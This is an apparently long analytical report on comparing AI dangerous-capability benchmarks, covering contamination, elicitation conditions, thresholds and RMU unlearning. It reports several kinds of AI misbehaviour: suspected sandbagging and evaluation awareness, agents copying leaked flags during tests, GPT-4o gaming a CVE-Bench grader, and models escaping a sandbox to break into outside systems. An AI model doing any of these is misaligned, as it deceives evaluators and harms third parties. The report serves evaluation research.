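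Developers still mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones. In the September card, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Two months later it reported results on CVE Rediscovery, its own test of whether a model can rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security. With so many flaws, the gap is far too large to be chance, and stating that the safeguards were off makes the comparison clearer. But both models are Anthropic's, so readers can't tell how OpenAI's would compare.

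Other companies can't run some of the newest biology tests at all. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Using unpublished results keeps the answers out of the training data, but it also means that only OpenAI can run the test. With only 21 results, even a simple right-or-wrong test would have a standard error of about 11 points at a score of 50 per cent.

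OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the biology tests that bear on the "High" threshold, those that bear on the "Critical" threshold, and those that OpenAI ran only for information. Readers can therefore see which results OpenAI meant to count towards its decision.

### How well the reports explain their tests

Reed and colleagues measured how much developers disclose about their testing. They used STREAM, a reporting standard for question-based tests in chemistry and biology, which they had helped write with experts from government, academia and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

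The three researchers examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them independently judged whether the developer had satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. All three then settled disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and invited the companies to object. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time.

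Across all the tests, at least one developer had fully or partially satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria. No single test came close to that number:

| Report | Criteria at least partially satisfied, best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No developer satisfied the remaining seven criteria for any test. According to Reed and colleagues, the most notable omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The missing elicitation details matter most for comparing developers, because they include most of the conditions that have to match.

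For the virology test, Google DeepMind also gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. They note that the virology experts took a harder form of the test than Gemini did.

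Publishing an example question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a course of action. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed. They also suggest that an independent third party check any elicitation methods a developer considers too sensitive to publish, and confirm publicly that the methods were sound.

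These counts shouldn't be used to rank the industry, because the researchers chose companies that already disclosed more than most, and the reports predate the standard. Meeting a criterion shows only that a developer described its method, and the method could still be poor. But without that description, a reader can't check whether two scores are comparable.

### One tester for many models

An outsider who runs the same test on many companies' models can set most of the conditions in advance. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, began doing so in 2025 with models from 15 developers. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and includes public tests such as WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench and Cybench.

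Concordia gives models a capability score, a safety score and an overall Risk Index. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices, even though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the leaders on biology tests. Safeguards evidently lower the index, so the capability score is the better guide to what a model could do without them.

Concordia's report for the third quarter of 2025 found that the top score on Cybench had risen from 25.0 to 40.0 within a year. xAI reported 43 for Grok 4, higher than any score Concordia had measured, although Concordia monitors the Grok family too. But Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a score of 40 per cent is 16 tasks and xAI's 43 is presumably 17, a difference well within chance. xAI's removal of safeguards might also explain the difference, if Concordia tested the versions that ordinary customers use.

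A much larger gap could appear without anyone making a mistake. Anthropic also published Cybench results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Concordia also tested. If a developer reports pass@10 and Concordia allows a single attempt, the developer's figure could be twice as high for the same model. The first thing to check is the number of attempts, then the token budget and the safeguards.

Concordia's top score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 88.0, and xAI reported 79 for Grok 4. If both used all 1,987 questions, each score has a standard error below one point, which is too small to explain the nine-point gap. Either Concordia's top score came from a model that did better than Grok 4, or the test conditions differed.

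SecureBio has a similar project for biology. Its public dashboard has results for models from nine companies over more than three years, on more than a dozen measures. SecureBio runs every model through the same pipeline with identical configurations. This fills much of the gap that Ho and Berg described, since readers can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same virology test under the same conditions. The dashboard also combines the results into a single index of biological capability.

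Ho and Berg point out that third parties often can't test the newest models before release, and that some earlier studies didn't name the models they had tested. SecureBio did get early access to OpenAI's models, including "railfree" variants without biological safeguards. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on one task about screening DNA orders, the railfree variant outperformed every model that SecureBio had previously tested. If those earlier models ran with safeguards, some of the lead could be due to their refusals.

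Using the same configuration for every model can also be unfair, because a harness that suits one model may hold back another. For example, o4-mini did badly on CyberGym partly because it kept asking for confirmation. Vals AI, a company that tests models, runs them all in one simple harness, on flaws that came to light after those in CyberGym. Its results fairly show how models perform in that harness, but not the most that each could do. A reasonable compromise is to fix the resources, such as the token budget and the number of attempts, and let evaluators adjust the prompts and tools to each model.

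Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Most of the results concern behaviour. According to the news site iAfrica, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. These comparisons are useful for choosing a model, but they don't measure whether it could help with a weapon.

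### The argument from a model already released

Developers and outsiders use comparisons to argue that a new model adds little risk. The simplest version is that the new model scores below one that is already public, so anyone seeking dangerous help could get more from the public one. The argument is attractive because nobody has to decide which score is dangerous. It can be a good argument for a model clearly weaker than its rivals, but it depends on several conditions that developers don't always meet.

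The test has to be able to detect a difference between models. On the single-answer form of the virology test, o3 scored the same as the earlier o1, so a reader could have concluded that o3 added nothing to the risk. On the harder form, o1 scored 35 per cent, nine points below o3. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have scored about as high as the easier form allowed.

Both models also need the same effort at elicitation. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test too little, since finding a danger means extra safeguards and delay. This incentive is a particular problem when a developer compares its new model with someone else's, because weak elicitation makes the new model look safer. A model might also lower its own score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and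 that scores on its High-level biology tests fell slightly. He worries that the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. The slight fall is weak evidence for both sandbagging and lower capability.

Even a fair comparison of ability can be misleading about risk if the two models have different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is public, but only behind filters that block most biology research. If another company released the weights of a model that scored slightly lower, users could remove any safeguards and run it on their own machines, so it could add much more risk despite being less capable. The right comparison is with what people can get from Fable 5.2, including by getting past its safeguards.

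SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra also found "mixed changes relative to earlier models" in biology, which is good evidence against a sudden increase in capability there. But SecureBio considered its most consequential finding to be a change in refusals, which a comparison of capability scores would not have revealed.

Developers sometimes use a weaker version of the argument, in which the new model is only slightly better than the last. This is riskier because small gains add up. If five successive models each improve by 3 points on a 40-task test, each gain could easily be due to chance, but the fifth model scores 15 points above the starting point. thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology results, which rise modestly with each model, writing that "the frog continues to boil". Developers could largely solve this problem by also comparing each new model with one fixed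 reference model.

### Thresholds tied to a named benchmark

Developers can also compare a model's score with a threshold written into a safety policy. A developer might promise, for instance, to add safeguards when a model passes 50 per cent on a particular test. METR noted that xAI and Magic rely on benchmark numbers more than most developers do.

If a developer commits to a number in advance, outsiders know what score would change its decision, and if the test is public, they can check whether the developer kept its promise. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they studied gave such a number.

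A threshold score means little unless the test conditions are specified too. If xAI had set a threshold of 65 per cent on the virology test, Grok 4 would have crossed it in the web version but not through the API. With a threshold of 50 per cent, o3 would have crossed it on the single-answer form but not on the other. A developer could honestly comply with a policy that specified only a score and still have some freedom to choose the outcome. The policy would also have to specify the subset, prompts, tools, attempts, budget and safeguards.

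Chance can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold when its true ability is close to it. Suppose a model's true ability corresponds to a score of 55 per cent and the threshold is 50. On a 40-task test, it would score below the threshold about 21 per cent of the time. On 1,507 independent tasks, this would almost never happen. A cautious developer could apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model's true ability is above the threshold. That means applying them from a score of about 38 per cent with 40 tasks, or about 48 per cent with 1,507. Under this policy, small tests therefore trigger safeguards for many models that don't need them.

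Anthropic has had this problem with a threshold based on an estimate instead of a benchmark. Under its policy on automated AI research, the threshold is met if AI is doubling the pace of progress. For a later internal model close in ability to Mythos 5.2, thezvi cites a central estimate of a 1.88-times speedup, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He argues that Anthropic therefore could not rule out that the threshold had been met. Anthropic first judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short, then said a day after the model's release that the model had met the threshold, based on what Anthropic expected from future models.

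Some developers use benchmark scores as a warning and leave the final decision to a wider review. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the main one, according to the Future of Life Institute's table. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" similarly, but internally. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing such figures in advance without making them binding, because the evidence can be hard to interpret. Treating scores as a warning seems the better use of a public benchmark, since they are far from measuring real harm. But the developer could still explain away an alert, so outsiders would need to see both the figure and the reasons for any decision not to act on it.

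## How published items reach a model and raise its score

A developer can state all its test conditions and still report a score that is too high if its model has seen the answers. This problem, called contamination, is the usual objection to publishing test items. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), it matters most for public or reused tests. Evaluators need to know how the answers reached the model, because a remedy for one route often doesn't block the others.

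### Items and write-ups in the training data

Developers train language models on text from across the web, so anything posted publicly may end up in the training data. Test answers also appear outside the test's own download page. After a hacking competition, contestants often publish write-ups explaining how they solved each challenge, and these can include the flag. A model that has trained on a write-up can sometimes give the flag without hacking anything. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated hacking systems, describes models that wrote out a whole session in one response, including imagined output from the target system, and ended with a flag memorised in training.

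The same review mentions a project that left out challenges from the platform HackTheBox because so many write-ups of them are public. HackTheBox is one of the four sources of Cybench's tasks, according to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025).

A model can also know an answer from the material the question writer used, even if the question itself never leaked. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this derivative contamination and gives the example of a private genetics test whose writers took the items from published case reports. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the reports are already on the web. CyberGym has the same problem, since the software flaws it uses and their repairs were public before the test existed.

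Whether earlier exposure should count against a score depends on what the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues treat it as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score by some means other than the ability being tested. WMDP is meant to measure hazardous knowledge, so a model that learned a fact from a virology paper earns its point fairly, but one that has only memorised that the answer to a certain question is C does not. CyberGym is meant to measure whether a model can work out how to trigger a flaw, so remembering the original bug report is a shortcut.

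### Paraphrases and synthetic copies

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, but they mostly search for matching text. This search misses paraphrases, as well as similar exercises written by another language model.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 to find out how common such copies are. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words or code. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of a set of harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. A language model judged which pairs were duplicates. In a hand-checked sample, it missed up to 30 per cent of some kinds of duplicate and wrongly flagged at most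 5.5 per cent of the pairs that were not duplicates.

Short programming exercises have many close copies. Thousands of people have written code to flatten a nested list, for example. Questions about virology protocols probably have fewer close copies.

To measure how such copies affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half, including the half left out of training. When only 4 in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates, the rate they estimated for ordinary training data, scores on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

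Accuracy on related tests mostly did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", because the model had become better at MuSR questions without becoming noticeably better at reasoning. The evidence that its reasoning did not improve is weaker than the evidence that it got better at MuSR questions. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on the related test they used for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24, so the test may have been too hard to show a real improvement.

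This finding makes it harder to detect contamination by comparing scores on published and held-out items from the same test. If training on some items raises the score on all of them, the two scores can match even though both are inflated.

### Practice on similar tasks

Developers can also deliberately train a model on tasks like those in a test. Hacking competitions suit this well because hundreds of them have left behind challenges and detailed solutions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, gained 13.1 percentage points across three standard hacking tests after fine-tuning on competition write-ups. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* instead trained models on runnable challenges, then tested them on Cybench and two other public sets.

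A gain like this may be entirely real. Someone who repairs a hundred bicycles becomes a better mechanic and will do better on the bicycle test from the start of this report. Memorizing that the answer to the question about the skipping chain is B would also raise their score, but it wouldn't help them fix a bicycle. If the practice challenges differ from the test challenges, the model has probably learned some hacking that an attacker could use too, so the higher danger score is correct and shouldn't be discounted as contamination. If the practice material includes write-ups of the test challenges, part of the gain is memory. The survey therefore calls for standard ways of keeping training tasks and test tasks apart.

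A claim by the security firm Armadin is hard to interpret for this reason. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports co-founder David Slater's statement that the company's agents beat all the public tests of hacking ability within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. Armadin sells AI red-teaming, and the article gives no scores, test conditions or outside confirmation. Even if the claim is accurate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the result came from general hacking skill, how much from practice on test-like tasks, and how much from the human experts. Slater concluded that the public tests were "totally saturated", but tests can become saturated without contamination.

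### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can look up the answers while it takes the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations for such cases, and people checked the successful ones. On Cybench, CAISI found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a challenge, and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a write-up, searched it for text in the flag format, and submitted what it found. CAISI also discovered that some agents had found a Cybench flag without the internet, because someone had accidentally left it in a configuration file.

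These cases were rare. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that leaked solutions account for at least 0.3 per cent of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1 per cent of its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The search could have missed some cases. The figures come from models of 2025 and earlier, and only the newer and more capable agents succeeded by using leaked solutions on Cybench.

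The rate can be much higher when the test is old and the agent has a search tool. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to a hacking agent and ran it on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of challenges from university-level competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The agent's success rate rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it relied on a write-up. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

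Some of that improvement is legitimate, because human contestants also look up techniques during a competition. Blocking internet access prevents the copying but also removes a tool that a real attacker would have.

Blocking internet access can fail, too. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI first said that the break-in had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the attack targeted the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues, who describe the dispute, note that this was a single incident with safety settings deliberately relaxed, so it shows that isolation can fail but not how often.

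They also conclude that each evaluator has to check its own logs, because the maker of a test can't certify that nobody's model will look up the answers. Whether a model does so depends on the model and on the tools it has in a particular run.

Contamination is different from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a weakness in the scoring. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a specific bug. It instead flooded the server with random data, and the scoring system counted this as a success. This kind of cheating doesn't require the test to be published. CAISI found it in at least 4.8 per cent of its logs from a partly private version of the test.

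### How much leaked items add to a score

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let p be the share of items that a model can solve honestly, a the share of items that leaked, and m the chance that the model answers a leaked item from memory when it couldn't otherwise solve it. Leaks only help on the items that the model would have failed, which are 1 − p of the total. Of those, a share a leaked and the model recalls a share m, so the observed score is:

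p + a·m·(1 − p)

Suppose a test has 100 items and the model can solve 40 without recalling their answers. Half of the other 60 leaked, and the model recalls the answers to 80 per cent of those 30, or 24 items. It scores 64 per cent instead of 40.

Contamination raises weak models' scores the most, because they would otherwise fail more of the items they have memorised. With the same leak, a model whose true rate is 5 per cent would score 43 per cent, and one whose true rate is 80 per cent would score 88 per cent, so the gap between them would shrink from 75 points to 45.

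If every model has the same exposure, the scores are too high but the ranking doesn't change. Unequal exposure can reverse the ranking, so inflated danger scores don't always err on the side of safety. For example, an older model might be able to solve 40 per cent of the items without leaks but score 64 because of them, while a newer one can solve 55 per cent and has much less exposure, with a·m at 0.1. The newer model would score about 60, so its developer could argue that it adds no risk beyond the older public model, although it is considerably more capable.

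The formula assumes that hard and easy items are equally likely to leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items leak more often, since specialists write the hard ones in more controlled settings and circulate them less widely. If half the items are easy, with a true solve rate of 70 per cent, and half are hard, with a rate of 10 per cent, the average is still 40 per cent. The observed score is 52 per cent if only the easy half leaks, but 76 per cent if only the hard half does. Cybench may be closer to the second case, because its hardest tasks come from public competitions, as its easy ones do.

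An m of 0.8 may also be too high for tasks that require long reasoning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete tests, mostly in mathematics and science. The second version's average score was 53.3 per cent, compared with 42.5 for the clean version. Every item had leaked, so a is 1, and the formula gives an m of only about 0.19. Recall is probably easier when the answer is a short flag or one of four letters.

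The formula has no term for the gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found on unseen items. That gain raises p on one particular test without raising the ability the test is meant to measure.

### How evaluators look for leaks

The easiest precaution is a canary string, a unique run of characters that the test maker puts in the test's files. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two uses for it. Developers can filter out any web page that contains the string, and evaluators can check whether a model reproduces it, which would suggest that the model trained on the files. But people can copy a question without the string, contestants' write-ups never had it, and developers may not filter for it.

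Developers can also search their training data for text that overlaps with test items. Outsiders usually can't, because most companies don't release the data. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filtering methods to the semantic duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent. All the methods together removed 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP ones. Developers can miss even exact copies. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5 per cent of the items in ZebraLogic, a test the Olmo team had used to report the model's performance. The team has since fixed the error.

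An evaluator who cannot see the training data can still test whether a model has memorised a question. One method is to give the model the question's opening words and see whether it reproduces the rest exactly. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to work out from the question, so a match suggests memorisation.

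These methods can disagree widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. A search for overlapping text flagged 13.8 per cent of them, while memory probes on six models flagged 72.5 per cent. The search may have missed paraphrases, or the probes may have raised false alarms.

The hidden-option probe can give false alarms. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried it on newly generated questions, which no model could have memorised. Three leading models guessed the missing option much less often than on older tests, but the paper suggests that patterns in some questions still helped them guess. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline from new questions before treating a guessing rate as evidence of a leak. A low rate doesn't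 rule out a leak, since a model may benefit from training on an item it can't recite.

Another approach is to change the wording of the items. Angulo and colleagues suggest new names, different numbers or an added irrelevant clause. They recommend choosing the changes before scoring, then reporting the scores on both versions with their uncertainty. A large drop suggests the model was relying on a familiar form, although rewording can also make a question harder. Contamination is still possible if the score doesn't drop, because a model that trained on paraphrases, or that knows the answer from the source document, will do well on both versions.

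Most of these methods assess a whole test and can't show whether a particular success was honest. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that logs of an agent's actions can show this. The logs are good evidence of copying but less useful for detecting recall. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of finding flaws in mobile apps, included an audit of 124 successful runs. The audit found that no agent given only the packaged app, without its source code, had succeeded by looking up the public source. The paper still could not rule out that the models had seen the relevant code in training.

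Readers rarely learn whether anyone checked for test items in the training data. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine model reports, test papers and third-party evaluations, and included 38 of these documents in the results. Only 5 per cent of the 38 fully addressed the possibility that the training data contained test items. The coders often disagreed, so the exact rate is uncertain, but very few of the documents came close to a full account.

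### Comparing old items with new ones

A model's training data ends at a date called its training cutoff. If the model does much better on items from before that date than on later ones, contamination is a likely explanation. Truong and colleagues recount an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older CodeForces problems and none of ten recent ones. A difference that large is almost impossible by chance, though the recent problems could also have been harder.

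Few studies have applied this or any other method to dangerous-capability tests. There appears to be no published contamination study of WMDP or LAB-Bench. The best evidence comes from hacking tests, but most of it is inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues split CyberGym's tasks by whether the flaw dated from before or after GPT-4.1's cutoff. The model reproduced 133 of the 1,365 earlier flaws (9.7 per cent) and 8 of the 142 later ones (5.6 per cent). A gap this large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time, and the team concluded that contamination had no strong effect. But with so few later flaws, the result is compatible with anything from no gap to one of about eight points, which would be most of the model's score on the earlier flaws.

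*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) made a similar comparison using flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It compared 58 flaws from before the cutoff with 42 from after it, and checked that the two groups contained similar kinds of flaw. Success did not depend noticeably on the date. This is somewhat reassuring because the groups are closer in size than CyberGym's, but a comparison of 100 cases could easily miss a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points.

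Sometimes there are hardly any new items to compare. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) included only three separate kernel flaws that were newer than the models' cutoffs. It also couldn't classify tasks as older or newer than the cutoff for one model, Kimi K2.5, because it had no first-hand source for that date. Even when a developer states a cutoff, outsiders can't verify it. New items also don't stay new, because a flaw that is secret one week can be public the next, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*.

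The kernel test relies less on dates because it changes the target in every run. For example, the agent may have to read eight bytes from a randomly chosen place in memory, so a memorised answer would not work. A memorised exploit could still help the agent find the flaw.

Evaluators can also write new items or take them from a competition that is still running. Lee and colleagues entered three models from 2024 and 2025 in five live hacking competitions. On average, the models solved 6.3 per cent of the live challenges, compared with 14.4 per cent on NYU CTF Bench. If the whole gap came from memory, a·m would be about 0.09 under the formula. Recalling the answers to about 9 per cent of the challenges would thus more than double the score.

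But the live challenges may have been harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks hacking competitions, suggest similar difficulty overall, but the ratings are coarse and apply to whole events. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. The three models came out in the same order on both tests, so the old test was still useful for ranking them.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use any earlier knowledge of the challenges. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. If the two sets of runs are independent, a fall that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The experiment also relies on the models obeying the instruction, and the instruction might have made them more hesitant in general.

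### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination involves SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary coding. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

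One reason was contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and repair from the task's identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another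 model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

The audit is strong evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material. OpenAI also says that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

The other reason was faulty items. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these difficult tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 per cent of the full set. Some tests required a particular implementation that the description never mentioned, and others checked for extra features.

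Faulty items lower scores and leaked items inflate them, but the two problems interact. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 per cent. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore on faulty tasks, which a model could hardly pass without having seen the answer. Passing one suggested that the model had memorised it.

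Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also rates the test as flawed. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. When OpenAI questioned models on that test, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken.

CyberGym has faulty items too. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined all 1,507 tasks and judged the materials inconsistent in 338 (22.4 per cent). In 110 of these, the description and the repair both concerned a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report, so an agent could pass without triggering the reference flaw. The audit didn't measure contamination, but when a description is misleading, a model that remembered the original bug report might do better than one that hadn't seen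 it, much as GPT-5.2 did on SWE-bench Verified.

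## Training and filtering that lower a danger score

Leaked answers raise a model's score, but a developer can also lower the score through training or filtering. A developer may prefer a low score on a danger test, because a high one can mean expensive safeguards or lost sales. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few cybersecurity partners and said it had no plans for a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision.

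A company that sells hacking skill has the opposite incentive. Armadin, the security firm that claimed to have beaten every public hacking test, sells AI red-teaming, so a high score helps its sales. A large developer can have both incentives, since its customers may pay for the same skill that it treats as a danger in its safety policy.

None of the studies below shows a developer acting on the incentive to lower a danger score to escape safeguards. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the ability and accepted the consequences. But training that removes a danger can produce the same score as training that only hides it, so outsiders need a way to tell the two apart even if they trust the developer's motives.

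### Unlearning against WMDP

Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly as a target for unlearning, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may expose it. If a developer could remove the knowledge, an attacker couldn't retrieve it even with a successful jailbreak.

The WMDP paper also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which later researchers still use as a baseline. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its own method with RMU.

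A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU retrains the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one layer while other text produces almost the same activations as before:

1. The researchers collect a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of ordinary text. For biology, the forget set consists of papers that the question writers had used for WMDP. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set comes from Wikipedia.
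2. They choose a layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training.
3. They run the forget text through the model and measure how far its activations are from c·u, a point a long way out in that direction. This is the forget loss.
4. They run the retain text through the model and measure how far its activations have moved from those of the original model. This is the retain loss.
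5. They adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses, and repeat.

In symbols, with h_new(t) and h_old(t) for the activations of the retrained and original models at token t:

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The number c sets how far the target is from zero, and α sets how strongly the training protects ordinary knowledge. Suppose each token had only two activations, and a token in a virology paper produced (1, 2). If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 100, the target is (60, 80), and the forget loss for that token starts at 59² + 78² = 9,565. Training moves the activations towards (60, 80), which the later layers were never trained to process. A token in an article about football starts with a retain loss of zero, and any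 change in its activations adds to the total loss.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general ability. These are their results for three open-weight models, with MT-Bench as a test of conversation:

| Model | WMDP biology, % | WMDP cybersecurity, % | MMLU, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
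| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The WMDP scores fell nearly to the 25 per cent that guessing would give, and general knowledge hardly changed. Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving its biology score at 43.8 per cent or higher and lowering its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

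The MMLU average hides some damage. RMU preserved accuracy on college biology and computer science but greatly reduced it on virology and computer security, the topics closest to the hazards. MMLU has 57 topics, so if all counted equally, a 30-point drop in two of them would lower the average by only about one point. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single term from the forget set in a harmless question could make models trained this way misbehave.

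Zephyr-7B's accuracy after RMU fell on the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld, as it did on the public ones. This is evidence that RMU lowered accuracy on biology questions broadly and not just on the published ones, which it never used for training.

Some later methods do train on the items. *EvoMU* (2026) uses WMDP's biology questions both as its forget set and as its test, where lower accuracy counts as success. A model could succeed by losing the answers to those questions while keeping the rest of its knowledge. This would be the reverse of contamination, because exposure to the items would lower the score instead of raising it.

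### Whether the knowledge is gone

The unpublished questions test how widely unlearning works, but not whether someone could recover the knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this in two ways. They trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the unlearned models' activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak against Yi-34B, using one prompt from each subject. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. Even so, they noted that RMU changes only three layers and "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

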